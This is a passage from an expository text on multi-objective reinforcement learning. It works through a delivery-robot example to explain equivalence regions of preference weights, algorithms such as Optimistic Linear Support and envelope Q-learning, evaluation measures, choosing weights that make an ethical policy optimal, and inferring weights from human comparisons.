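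The definition applies to policies as well as routes. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there are $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. This number is finite, though it can be huge, and every weight vector makes at least one of these policies optimal. So finitely many equivalence regions cover all the weight vectors.

Each policy's region is convex, which means that it contains every blend of any two of its members. Suppose $\pi$ is optimal at both $\mathbf w$ and $\mathbf w'$, and let $\pi'$ be any other policy. Then

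$$\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf v(\pi)\ge\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf v(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbf w'\cdot\mathbf v(\pi)\ge\mathbf w'\cdot\mathbf v(\pi').$$

Multiplying the first inequality by $\lambda$ and the second by $1-\lambda$, for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and adding them gives

$$\big(\lambda\mathbf w+(1-\lambda)\mathbf w'\big)\cdot\mathbf v(\pi)\ \ge\ \big(\lambda\mathbf w+(1-\lambda)\mathbf w'\big)\cdot\mathbf v(\pi').$$

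An engineer who knows that B is optimal at 0.45 and at 0.70 therefore knows that it is optimal everywhere in between.

There are often far fewer regions than policies. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated a firefighting task with two values, 400 states and 5 actions, which has more than $10^{279}$ deterministic policies. They trained a policy that takes the weights as an input, ran it with 50 evenly spaced weight combinations, and found only 5 different points on the front. In a driving task with three values, 50 combinations gave 14 points. Both counts come from a learned policy run on a grid of weights, so they could miss a narrow region.

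The counting argument fails if the agent has a continuous range of options, such as every possible steering angle. Suppose the robot could achieve any outcome on the quarter-circle $\text{speed}^2+\text{safety}^2=100$. Its best outcome would point in the same direction as its weight vector, so any change in the weights' direction, however small, would change its behaviour.

### The cone of directions at a corner

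On the polygon of achievable outcomes, each equivalence region belongs to a corner. The weight vectors that select a corner $\mathbf v$ are those in the set

$$N(\mathbf v)=\{\mathbf w:\ \mathbf w\cdot(\mathbf v-\mathbf u)\ge0\ \text{ for every achievable outcome }\mathbf u\}.$$

Multiplying $\mathbf w$ by a positive number leaves the inequalities true, so the vectors that satisfy them form a cone, a set of rays from the origin. The equivalence region is the set of vectors in this cone whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1.

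Two edges of the polygon meet at B. The edge from C to B runs in the direction (4, −3), so its outward perpendicular is (3, 4). The edge from B to A runs in the direction (2, −5), so its outward perpendicular is (5, 2). The cone at B contains every direction between these two perpendiculars. Rescaling each so that its components sum to 1 gives weights on speed of 3/7 and 5/7, which are the two switching points.

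The cone at B is about 31 degrees wide and the polygon's interior angle there is about 149 degrees. In two dimensions these always add up to 180, so the sharper the corner, the wider its region. The width of a region doesn't measure how reasonable its policy is. Suppose the robot had another policy with outcome (6.1, 6.5), just outside the edge between B and C. That policy would be optimal only for weights between about 0.417 and 0.441. Many people might like such a balanced compromise, but someone who picked weights at random would rarely find it.

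With three values, the possible weight vectors form a triangle, divided into polygons that each contain the weights selecting one policy. Two polygons share a side if their policies are neighbours on the front, and several polygons meet at a point if their policies are corners of the same flat face. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* tests whether a face of the surface belongs to the front by using the perpendiculars of the flat sides that meet there. The face belongs if some non-negative combination of these perpendiculars is positive in every entry.

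The same paper proves that in discounted problems, as with long-run averages, the policies at neighbouring corners differ in only one state, provided the agent may start in any state and barring special coincidences of rewards and probabilities. Moving the weights from one region to the next therefore typically changes one decision, though that decision may greatly affect the outcome. An observer sees no difference until the agent reaches the state where the policies differ.

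### Little conflict or little choice

If one policy is best on every value, it is optimal for every weight vector. A robot that could choose only between B and F would always follow B.

Perfect positive correlation between the values has an even stronger effect. Suppose that every outcome satisfies $\text{safety}=a+b\cdot\text{speed}$, with $b$ positive. The weighted score is then

$$(1-w)\,a+\big(w+(1-w)\,b\big)\cdot\text{speed},$$

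and the number multiplying speed is positive at every weight. All weights then produce the same ranking of all outcomes, not just the same winner.

An imperfect correlation predicts behaviour poorly because it depends on all the policies, while the agent's choice depends only on the best ones. Across the robot's six policies, the correlation between speed and safety is −0.80. Adding twenty policies in which the robot breaks down and scores zero on both would raise the correlation to 0.43 without moving any switching point. Adding a single policy with outcome (11, 10) to the original six would leave the correlation negative, at −0.27, but that policy would be best at every weight.

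*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, on its benchmarks, the gradients of pairs of objectives conflicted in 30–55% of training steps, meaning that a policy change that improved one objective would have worsened the other. This suggests that the objectives were compatible for much of the training, but it does not show how much of one objective the finished policies must give up to improve another.

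A restriction on the available policies can hide even a sharp conflict between values. Suppose a speed limiter rules out every policy with a speed above 4, leaving C, D and F. Every weight on speed above 1/5 now selects C, including a weight of 1, at which only speed counts. Someone watching the robot might infer that it values safety, when the limiter is keeping it from going faster.

### Policies that do not respond to their weights

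Many algorithms train one neural network that takes the weights as an extra input and should behave well for any weights. If the network ignores that input, different weights produce the same behaviour even where the best policies for those weights differ. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard measures can miss this fault.

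Expected utility, one of these measures, takes the best score for each weight vector from all the outcomes the network has produced, then averages these scores. A good outcome counts even if the network produced it in response to the wrong weights. Suppose the delivery robot's network reverses its input, treating a speed weight of 0.9 as 0.1. It follows D, which scores 0.9, when it should follow A, which scores 9. Over the full range of weights it still produces A, B, C and D, so its expected utility is the maximum, about 7.53 if all weights are equally likely. A network that always follows B would get 6.5, or 86% of the maximum, even though it ignores the weights.

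De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose measuring the rank correlation between the weight on each objective and the result on that objective. For ten evenly spaced speed weights from 0.05 to 0.95, Spearman's rank correlation with speed is 0.97 for a perfect delivery robot and −0.97 for the one that reads its input backwards. The perfect robot's correlation is below 1 because its speed doesn't change within an equivalence region, so a value slightly below 1 need not indicate a fault. The measure also assumes that a higher weight on an objective never lowers its result. This is true of optimal policies with two values, but it can fail with three or more because the balance between the other weights may change at the same time.

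Several problems in training can make different weights produce the same behaviour. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines algorithms that, after each attempt, replace the requested weights with weights matching the trade-off the agent achieved. A simulated hopping robot may fall within a few dozen steps and achieve only a narrow range of trade-offs, whatever weights the algorithm requested. The network then trains on a cluster of similar weights instead of the full range.

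*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* instead attributes the same behaviour to "premature scalarization", combining the objectives too early in each update. When an action is better than average for one objective and worse for another, the two signals partly cancel. The paper reports that 50–65% of the signal's magnitude cancelled at every update. It also proves that combining the objectives early discards useful information when they conflict and the algorithm's limit on the size of each update takes effect.

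Checking whether a better policy exists at a given weight distinguishes an unresponsive network from a wide equivalence region. A robot that follows B at both 0.45 and 0.70 is behaving correctly, because B is the best policy at both weights. If it also follows B at 0.9, it scores 7.7 when A would score 9.

### Same policy, same ranking, same answers

Two weight vectors may have the same best policy but rank most of the others differently. Here is how the six policies rank under two weight vectors that both select B.

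| Rank | Weight on speed 0.45 | Weight on speed 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B (6.35) | B (7.10) |
| 2 | C (6.20) | A (7.00) |
| 3 | E (5.55) | E (5.30) |
| 4 | D (4.95) | C (5.20) |
| 5 | A (4.50) | F (3.30) |
| 6 | F (3.55) | D (2.70) |

A and C tie when $10w=8-4w$, at $w=4/7$. C is better than A below that weight and worse above it, but the robot's behaviour doesn't change there because B beats both.

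The six policies form 15 pairs. In three pairs, one policy dominates the other, and each of the remaining 12 pairs has its own switching point. These 12 points divide the weights into 13 intervals with different rankings, but there are only four intervals with different best policies. Six of the 13 rankings put B first.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measure disagreement by "discordance", the fraction of pairs in a dataset that two value systems order differently. The weights 0.45 and 0.70 have a discordance of 5/15 over all the pairs, but zero if the dataset only compares B with each of the others.

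Two people can agree on every comparison in a dataset and still have different best policies. If the only comparison is between B and F, everyone prefers B, but the best policy is D for a person with a speed weight of 0.1 and A for a person with a speed weight of 0.9. Two weight vectors can therefore match in three different ways: they can rank all trajectories alike, share an optimal policy, or order the pairs in a particular dataset the same way.

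The distance between two sets of weights does not determine whether they select the same policy. To avoid redundant groups, the algorithm of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues merges two groups of people if their weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value. In the delivery example, this rule would merge 0.42 and 0.44, which select different policies, and keep 0.45 and 0.70 apart, although they select the same one. The algorithm sometimes produced two groups with different preferences but the same policies.

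*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) gives a general method for comparing such relations. The method groups all reward functions that produce the same result, such as the same ranking of trajectories or the same set of optimal policies. If every group that shares a ranking lies inside a group that shares optimal policies, knowing the ranking is enough to find an optimal policy. This holds for the delivery robot, since each of the 13 intervals lies inside one of the four regions. It holds in any deterministic environment, because the best policy there leads to the highest-ranked trajectory available from the starting state.

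### When outcomes are uncertain

In an uncertain environment, two agents can rank all trajectories in the same order and still choose different policies. Take three trajectories with outcomes x (10, 0), y (0, 10) and z (4, 4). One agent gives the first value a weight of 0.51, and the other gives it 0.59. Both rank x first, y second and z third. Each must choose between an action that always leads to y and a gamble that leads to x or z with equal probability.

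| Weight on the first value | x | y | z | Average of x and z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 4.55 | y for sure |
| 0.59 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.95 | the gamble |

The first agent values y almost as much as x, so it isn't worth risking z. The second agent loses little by gambling because it values y barely more than z. The ranking is the same at every weight between 0.5 and 0.6, but the choice switches at 8/15, or about 0.533. Skalse and colleagues conclude more generally that error-free comparisons of trajectories give only their order, which is not enough to find an optimal policy in a stochastic environment.

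Preferences between lotteries, meaning gambles over trajectories, contain more. By a classic result of von Neumann and Morgenstern, two agents who maximise expected scores agree about all lotteries only if one agent's scores are a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. Suppose agents with weights $w$ and $w'$ on the first value agreed about every lottery over x, y and z. Then there would be a positive $a$ and a constant $b$ with

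$$10w'=10aw+b,\qquad 10(1-w')=10a(1-w)+b,\qquad 4=4a+b.$$

Adding the first two equations gives $10=10a+2b$. Together with the third, this forces $a=1$ and $b=0$, so $w'=w$. Any two different weights therefore rank some pair of lotteries over these three trajectories differently. The same is true of any three outcomes that don't lie on a single line.

### Ties

One weight vector can also produce different behaviour in different agents. At $w=3/7$, a robot that follows B and a robot that follows C both act optimally, although one is twice as fast as the other.

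Ties can also make equivalence non-transitive. By the definition of Wilde and colleagues, 0.3 is equivalent to 3/7 because C is optimal at both, and 3/7 is equivalent to 0.6 because B is optimal at both. But 0.3 and 0.6 are not equivalent, because they have no optimal policy in common. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the whole set of optimal policies, so no other weight is equivalent to 3/7.

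Some ties hold over a whole range of weights. If two streets both gave the robot the outcome (8, 5), they would tie at every weight on speed and safety, though residents might care which street it used. Other ties, like the one between B, C and their mixtures, occur at a single weight.

Roijers and colleagues distinguish the set of all policies that are optimal for some weight from a coverage set, which needs only one optimal policy for each weight. The first set is unique. It would include both streets and, if the robot may randomise, every mixture of B and C. A coverage set can leave out one street and all the mixtures, so two correct algorithms may return different coverage sets.

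For a fixed problem, a weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of landing exactly on a point where the outcome switches. But designers tend to choose round numbers for both weights and rewards, which makes ties more common. If a designer sets the weight on speed to 0.2, C and D tie, and the robot's behaviour depends on how the software breaks ties.

### The same weights in another environment

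An equivalence region depends on the environment as well as the policy. Suppose roadworks make B impossible. The robots with weights 0.45 and 0.70, which had both chosen B, now choose C and A respectively. The regions of A and C now meet at 4/7, a switching point that had no effect while B was available. Adding an option can also separate the robots. If B stays open and a route with outcome (9, 3) becomes available, the first robot still prefers B, by 6.35 to 5.7, while the second takes the new route, by 7.2 to 7.1.

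Changing the probabilities can make two agents' behaviour diverge, even if the options stay the same. In the example with x, y and z, both agents take the gamble if the chance of x is 90%, but they choose differently if it is 50%. Roijers and colleagues note that the probabilities of the starting states can also affect whether a policy belongs to a coverage set.

Wilde and colleagues' factory robots travel between many start and goal points, so whether two sets of weights produce the same behaviour can depend on the trip. Each rule's weight is measured in units of time and is the time saving that would justify breaking the rule. Suppose one user sets a penalty of 20 seconds for crossing an area that robots should avoid and another sets 200 seconds. If the way round takes 10 seconds longer, both robots go round. If it takes 60 seconds longer, the first robot crosses the area and the second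 still goes round. Two weight vectors are interchangeable across all trips only if they share an optimal route on every trip. Adding a trip can therefore split the regions of interchangeable weights but never merge them. It also gives users another chance to reveal their weights, and an answer about one trip can rule out weights for another.

Moving to a new environment is riskier if the rewards themselves were learned from data. Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that depend on which state follows an action. Suppose crossing a bridge is equally likely to end on dry ground or on ice. A reward of 4 either way has the same average as a reward of 10 for dry ground and −2 for ice, so the two reward functions lead to the same policies. If the chance of ice rises to 90%, the first still averages 4, but the second averages −0.8.

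They prove that this kind of ambiguity can leave a learned reward function essentially unconstrained wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones. The theorem requires rewards that can vary with the next state. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use rewards that depend only on the current state and action, so their model avoids this source of ambiguity. The learned weights could still be wrong in the new environment, because data from the old one may not have distinguished a weight of 0.45 from one of 0.70.

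## Computing the best policy for every weight vector

When a problem has finitely many states and actions, some finite set of policies contains a best policy for every weight vector. An algorithm can therefore find this set before anyone has chosen the weights. Hayes and colleagues see this as an advantage for people whose priorities vary. A commuter who usually balances cost against time can switch to a faster policy on the day of an important meeting, without waiting for a new computation.

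If the rewards are known, finding the best policy for a single weight vector is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The difficulty is choosing which weight vectors to solve. A regular grid is the simplest choice, but it grows quickly with the number of values. A grid with steps of 0.1 has 11 weight vectors for two values, 66 for three and 8,008 for seven. Hayes and colleagues mention an analysis of tank purchases with about seventeen objectives, for which the grid would have more than five million weight vectors. A grid can also miss a policy that is optimal only over a narrow range of weights, and there is no way to tell from the results that the policy is missing.

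### Solving at the crossings

Optimistic Linear Support, an algorithm that Diederik Roijers and others developed, uses the policies it has already found to decide which weights to try next. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) describes and extends it.

In the delivery example, the algorithm starts by finding D, with all the weight on safety, and A, with all the weight on speed. Their scores cross where $10w=9-9w$, at $w=9/19$. The better of the two scores is lowest there, so the algorithm solves the problem at that weight and finds B. B's line crosses D's at 1/3 and A's at 5/7, which gives two more weights to try. Solving at 1/3 finds C, whose line crosses D's at 1/5 and B's at 3/7. Solving at the three remaining weights, 5/7, 1/5 and 3/7, finds no better policy.

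| Solve | Weight on speed | Best score so far | Optimistic ceiling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | – | finds D (9) |
| 2 | 1 | – | – | finds A (10) |
| 3 | 9/19 | 4.74 | 9.47 | finds B (6.42) |
| 4 | 1/3 | 6.00 | 7.19 | finds C (6.67) |
| 5 | 5/7 | 7.14 | 8.06 | no gain |
| 6 | 1/5 | 7.20 | 7.60 | no gain |
| 7 | 3/7 | 6.29 | 6.50 | no gain |

The ceiling determines the order of the solves. Each solve proves that no policy scores higher than a certain amount at that weight. After the first two, the algorithm knows that no policy has a safety above 9 or a speed above 10. The best outcome it can still hope for is (10, 9), which would score 9.47 at $w=9/19$. Finding B there adds the constraint

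$$9\cdot\text{speed}+10\cdot\text{safety}\le122.$$

Under these three constraints, a new policy could raise the best score by at most 1.19 at $w=1/3$ and 0.91 at $w=5/7$, so the algorithm tries 1/3 first. It calculates each upper bound with a small linear program, which takes much less computation than training a policy.

The algorithm only needs to check the crossings. Between two neighbouring crossings, the best score so far is a straight line and the best achievable score is a convex curve, so the gap between them is convex. A convex function on an interval is highest at one of the ends, so if there is no gap at either end, there is none in between. Alegre and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem by Cheng that extends this to any number of values. The seven solves are therefore enough to prove that A, B, C and D form a convex coverage set. Solving only at the grid weights 0, 0.5 and 1 finds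 D, B and A but misses C.

Every solve either finds a new policy or confirms a crossing, so with two values, computing a set of $n$ policies takes $2n-1$ solves. With four or more values, the crossings can far outnumber the policies.

A designer can stop sooner by accepting a small loss. After the fourth solve, the largest possible gain at any remaining crossing is 0.91, so stopping there guarantees a score within 0.91 of the best at every weight. The set is already complete at that point, but proving this takes the last three solves. In larger problems, the learning method may return only a nearly optimal policy. If each policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best for its weights, the final set is within $\varepsilon$ of the best at every weight.

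### Two ways to score an incomplete set

For a set of policies $\Pi$, the maximum utility loss is the largest amount by which the best policy in the set falls short, over all weight vectors:

$$L(\Pi)=\max_{\mathbf w}\Big[\max_{\pi}\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf v(\pi)-\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf v(\pi)\Big].$$

With only A, B and D, the maximum utility loss is 0.67, at $w=1/3$, where C would score 6.67 and the best of the three scores 6. If all weights are equally likely, the average loss is only 0.08, so leaving out C might barely change the result of a test on average scores.

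Researchers more often report hypervolume. They choose a reference point worse than the outcomes of interest and measure the region of outcomes above it that at least one policy in the set matches or beats on every value. With two values and a reference point of (0, 0), each policy covers a rectangle, and the hypervolume is the total area of the rectangles, counting any overlap once. B covers 8 × 5 = 40 and C covers 4 × 8 = 32. Their rectangles overlap by 20, so together they cover 40 + 32 − 20 = 52.

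| Policies found | Maximum utility loss | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 52 |
| A, B, D | 0.67 | 40 |
| B, C, D | 2 | 52 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 0 | 53 |

The two measures differ on which omission is worse. Leaving out A reduces utility by 2 units for a customer who cares only about speed, but it doesn't change the hypervolume, because A's rectangle has no height. If the reference point were moved to (−1, −1), leaving out A would reduce the hypervolume, but only from 72 to 70. Adding E raises the hypervolume even though no weights select E. Hypervolume suits someone who may want any point on the Pareto front, but the maximum utility loss is a more direct measure for someone who will choose by a weighted sum.

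### Combining policies already learned

Training a policy from scratch for every crossing can be slow. Alegre and colleagues reduce the work by storing each policy's expected future total on each value after every action in every state. These totals, called successor features, form vectors, so the agent can score a policy under new weights without further training.

The agent can also combine the policies it has stored. In each state, it calculates the score it would get from taking each action and then following each stored policy, and it picks the action with the highest score. The resulting policy is at least as good as any single stored policy and may be better, because the agent can draw on different stored policies in different states.

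Alegre and colleagues tested this on a standard benchmark in which a submarine on a 10 × 11 grid looks for treasure and receives a penalty for every step. After training only three policies, the agent could combine them to reproduce every policy in the convex coverage set. In a harder task, a robot arm with two joints had to reach for four targets, and neural networks estimated the successor features. The method solved the task after five rounds of training, while the competing methods had not matched it after three times as many rounds. However, one competing method had a higher hypervolume for the first six rounds.

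That rival method always trains next on the weights at which its current policies score lowest, and it stops when this lowest score no longer improves. Suppose it starts with B in the delivery example. B scores lowest at $w=0$, where training finds D. B and D together score lowest at $w=1/3$, where training finds C. The three together score lowest at $w=3/7$, where no policy does better, so the method stops without finding A. Its worst case is the best possible, but anyone who cares only about speed gets 2 units less than A would give them.

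Alegre and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on how far a new weight vector is from the nearest one the agent has solved. The loss at the new weights is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\phi_{\max}\,\|\mathbf w-\mathbf w_i\|,$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of a reward vector and $\mathbf w_i$ is the nearest solved weight vector. This bound gives a grid some guarantee, but a weak one. With two values, a discount factor of 0.99, reward vectors no longer than 1 and a grid in steps of 0.1, the loss could be as high as 14, on a scale where no total exceeds 100.

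### Moving from corner to corner

Optimistic Linear Support returns the corners of the Pareto front. With two values, joining neighbouring corners with straight lines gives the rest of the front. With three, the front is made of flat faces, and it is harder to tell which corners share a face. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* gives an algorithm that finds the corners and the faces together.

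The algorithm relies on policies at neighbouring corners typically differing in only one state. It solves one ordinary problem, with any positive weights, to find a first Pareto-optimal corner. Then it evaluates every deterministic policy that differs from this corner's policy in a single state and discards any that another of these policies dominates. It computes the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains the remaining outcomes and the current corner. Finally, it finds the faces of the hull that meet at the current corner and lie on the Pareto front, and adds their other corners to a queue. The algorithm repeats these steps, starting from the evaluation, for each corner in the queue until none is left.

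If the delivery robot's policies came from a problem of this kind, solving first at $w=1/2$ would give B. The search around B would find A and C, and the search around C would find D. At A and D, the algorithm would also find the edges to F, but it would reject them because the robot can do better on both values than it does at any point between their ends.

The number of rounds equals the number of corners on the front, so a front with many corners takes many rounds. In a problem with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, each round evaluates at most $|S|(|A|-1)$ neighbouring policies. The firefighting task of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues has 400 states and 5 actions, so each round evaluates at most 1,600 of more than $10^{279}$ policies. Evaluating a fixed policy is also easier than finding the best one. However, the method needs the exact transition probabilities, a state space small enough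 to list, and a nonzero probability of starting in every state.

A similar search can work without discounting, since Luo and Pappas later found the same one-state difference for long-run average costs.

### One network for all weights

A robot that works from camera images has too many states to list, and training a separate network for each crossing may take too much computation. A common alternative is to train one network that takes the weights as an input. Envelope Q-learning is a frequent starting point. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan introduced it in 2019 in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*.

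Its network takes a state $s$ and a weight vector $\mathbf w$ and predicts, for each action $a$, a vector $\mathbf Q(s,a,\mathbf w)$ of future totals, one for each value. Training moves each prediction towards the reward the agent has just received plus a discounted prediction for the next state $s'$:

$$\mathbf r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbf Q(s',a^*,\mathbf w^*),\qquad (a^*,\mathbf w^*)=\arg\max_{a',\mathbf w'}\ \mathbf w\cdot\mathbf Q(s',a',\mathbf w').$$

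An earlier version of this update searched only over actions and used the same weights throughout. Envelope Q-learning also searches over the weights given to the network, but still scores every prediction with the original $\mathbf w$. Suppose the delivery robot's network predicts the outcome of B for a speed weight of 0.5 but still predicts the outcome of F for a weight of 0.6. With the earlier update, training would have to find B again for 0.6. Envelope Q-learning uses B's outcome right away, because it scores 6.8 at this weight and F's scores only 3.4.

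Yang and colleagues prove that the exact form of the update converges. The proof assumes linear weights, so the method targets a convex coverage set and isn't designed to find a policy like E. In practice, they reuse each recorded step with many different weights and introduce the training objective gradually to make learning easier. They tested the method on the submarine task, a fruit-picking task, a dialogue system and the video game *Super Mario Bros.* In the video game, with random weights, it scored on average about twice as high as a network trained with the earlier update.

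Very different policies may still be hard to fit into one set of network parameters. Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), therefore train a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the parameters of another network. It takes a weight vector $\mathbf w$ and produces parameters $\phi(\mathbf w)$ for a policy network made for those weights. Predictions from hypernetworks can fluctuate a good deal during training, so Liu and colleagues blend them with a set of ordinary parameters $\theta_1$ that all weights share:

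$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_1+\alpha\,\phi(\mathbf w).$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how far each policy may depart from the shared one. At each training step, the algorithm draws several weight vectors at random, generates a policy for each, runs it, and stores the results with the weights. It then updates the hypernetwork and the shared parameters with a standard single-reward method.

Liu and colleagues prove that their model can represent a wider range of behaviour than PD-MORL, an earlier method with a single policy network, though this doesn't ensure that training will find those additional behaviours. They also prove that the policy their method generates is optimal, by showing that repeated updates converge to a fixed point. In experiments on the fruit-picking task and several simulated robots, the method beat the other methods tested on hypervolume and sparsity, a measure of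 how widely spaced the outcomes on the front are.

Liu and colleagues describe the result as dense coverage of the Pareto front. This is plausible for the simulated robots, whose actions are continuous and whose fronts may be curved. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, however, training on weighted sums does not push the network to produce anything between the corners of the front.

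Kubo and colleagues fill these gaps by replacing the weighted sum with a smooth version of the Chebyshev rule, which has exactly one best outcome for each positive weight vector. Their algorithm solves this non-linear problem as a series of linear ones. In each round, it measures how much a small improvement on each value would raise the current score and uses these rates as temporary weights. It then improves the policy under these weights, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous policy.

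Suppose the delivery robot has Chebyshev weights of 3/8 on speed and 5/8 on safety, with a smoothing constant of 1. If it follows B, its safety shortfall matters most, and the temporary weight on speed is only about 0.09, which pushes it towards safer policies. If it follows C, the temporary weight on speed is about 0.75, which pushes it back towards faster ones. The two pushes balance when the temporary weight on speed is 3/7, the weight at which B and C tie. The robot then follows B with probability about 0.42 and C otherwise.

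In small problems where the agent can list every state, the error in the score after $k$ rounds is at most a constant divided by $k$. Whichever round the algorithm stops at, the policy changes continuously with the weights. The neural version has no such guarantee. It trains one network to choose actions and another to predict future totals, both taking the weights as input, and it has to estimate the ideal point from data. On the eight benchmark tasks where it ranked best for hypervolume, it also did well on expected utility.

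Unlike Optimistic Linear Support, none of these networks provides a proof that no policy is missing. A network with a high hypervolume or expected utility may also still show the unresponsiveness to weights that de las Heras Molins and colleagues describe.

### Weights that make a chosen policy optimal

A designer may instead start from a policy and look for weights that would lead an agent to adopt it. If the alternatives are known, this is a linear program:

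$$\max_{\mathbf w,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf w\cdot\big(\mathbf v(\pi^*)-\mathbf v(\pi)\big)\ge t\ \text{ for every other policy }\pi,$$

with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Here $\pi^*$ is the policy the designer wants and $t$ is its lead over the closest rival. For B, the solution is a speed weight of 4/7, where B scores 6.71 and its closest rivals, A and C, both score 5.71. For E, the largest possible $t$ is −0.71, which proves that no weights will make the robot choose it.

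*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to build environments in which an agent learns to respect several moral values while it pursues its own goal. The paper treats this goal as one more value, achievement. In its example, a self-driving car has the values of safety, comfort and achievement, and the behaviour it learns depends on how the designer orders them.

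In an earlier paper, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) take the same approach. They define a value system as a strict order of priority among values and call the best policy under this order the ethical policy. They prove that, for any finite problem and any such order, some set of positive weights makes every optimal policy ethical, and they give a worked example.

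The proof shows how extreme these weights must be. If safety comes first for the delivery robot, the ethical policy is D. Every other policy is faster but less safe. Compared with D, A gains 10 units of speed and loses 9 of safety, B gains 8 and loses 4, and C gains 4 and loses 1. C gains the most speed per unit of safety lost, so D is best once a unit of safety counts for more than 4 units of speed. The speed weight is then below 1/5, the switching point between C and D.

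For larger problems, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues first compute the policies that are optimal for some positive weights and pick out the ethical one. They assume that incentives cost the designer something, so they fix the weight on achievement at 1 and use a linear program to find the remaining weights that minimize the ethical policy's total score while it still beats every other policy by a small margin $\varepsilon$.

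In the 2023 version of the car example, the car earns a reward for reaching its destination and incurs penalties for hitting pedestrians or driving over bumps. Safety ranks first, then comfort, then achievement. Fourteen policies are each optimal for some set of positive weights. The ethical policy scores 6 on achievement and incurs no penalties, while the policy that maximises achievement alone scores 10 but incurs expected penalties of 20 and 7.5 on the other two values. The linear program gives weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. With these weights, a car using a basic learning algorithm learned the ethical policy.

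Safety has the highest priority here but the smallest weight. A collision already loses the car 10 points, compared with 1 for an ordinary step, so even a modest weight on safety is enough to make it avoid collisions. Reading the weights as the designer's priorities would therefore reverse their order.

Weights that minimise the program's objective can also leave little room for learning errors. For the delivery robot, the same program would make a unit of safety worth only slightly more than 4 units of speed, which leaves D just $\varepsilon$ ahead of C. A learner whose estimates are off by more than $\varepsilon$ could settle on C, even though the guarantee for an exact optimiser still holds. A designer worried about learning errors could accept a higher objective value in exchange for a wider margin.

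The designer knows the ethical policy before computing any weights, so the method is most useful when a separate agent will do the learning. Most of the computation goes into finding the candidate policies. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured this in artificial grid worlds with seven cells along each dimension and one dimension per value.

| Values | States | Time to find the candidate policies | Time to find the weights |
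|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 5.8 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 11.6 minutes | 0.004 seconds |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours | 0.006 seconds |

Each extra value multiplies the number of states by 7, but computing time grows faster, by a factor of about 8, then 14, then 25 as values are added. Almost all the grid worlds with more than seven values took over ten hours. If people later change the order of their values, the designer can keep the candidate policies and repeat only the sorting and the linear program, which take a fraction of a second.

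## Learning weights from comparisons and demonstrations

A designer who knows which policy is right can calculate weights that produce it. More often nobody knows the right policy, and the weights have to be learned from the people the agent serves. Lu, Mannion and Mason, in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a portfolio manager who cares more about profit than risk but can't say whether the weight on profit should be 0.7 or 0.8. The manager can still say which of two portfolios is better, or pick stocks for an algorithm to learn from. Comparisons and demonstrations like these are the two main kinds of evidence about weights.

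### Each answer removes some of the weights

Suppose the grounding is known and the person never makes a mistake. Write $\mathbf A(\tau)$ for the list of a trajectory's alignments with each value. If the person prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$, the weights must satisfy

$$\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf d\ge 0,\qquad \mathbf d=\mathbf A(\tau)-\mathbf A(\tau').$$

The weights for which the two trajectories tie form a plane through the origin, perpendicular to $\mathbf d$. The answer rules out the weights on one side of this plane. Each answer therefore divides the triangle of possible weights along a straight line when there are three values, or divides the range of possible weights at a single point when there are two.

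Take a customer of the delivery robot whose weight on speed is 0.5.

| Answer | What it implies | Weights on speed still possible |
|---|---|---|
| B over C | $w>3/7$ | 0.429 to 1 |
| B over A | $w<5/7$ | 0.429 to 0.714 |
| A over D | $w>9/19$ | 0.474 to 0.714 |
| E over A | $w<6/11$ | 0.474 to 0.545 |

After two answers, the robot can determine that it should follow B. The next two answers narrow the range without changing the policy. The other 11 comparisons among the six policies would not narrow it further, because their switching points lie outside the remaining range or because one policy dominates the other, as with B and F.

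Lu and colleagues describe several interactive methods that work this way. Each reply shrinks the set of admissible weights until an approximate weight vector remains. The number of replies needed depends on which questions the algorithm selects.

The approach cannot recover from a single mistaken choice. If the customer carelessly picks C over B, the algorithm discards every weight above 3/7, including the true one. When the customer later picks A over D, which requires a weight above 9/19, no weights are left.

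### Allowing for mistakes

The Bradley-Terry model treats an answer as evidence instead of proof. It assumes that people usually choose the trajectory with the higher score, and that they make more mistakes when the scores are close:

$$P(\tau\succ\tau')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf d}}.$$

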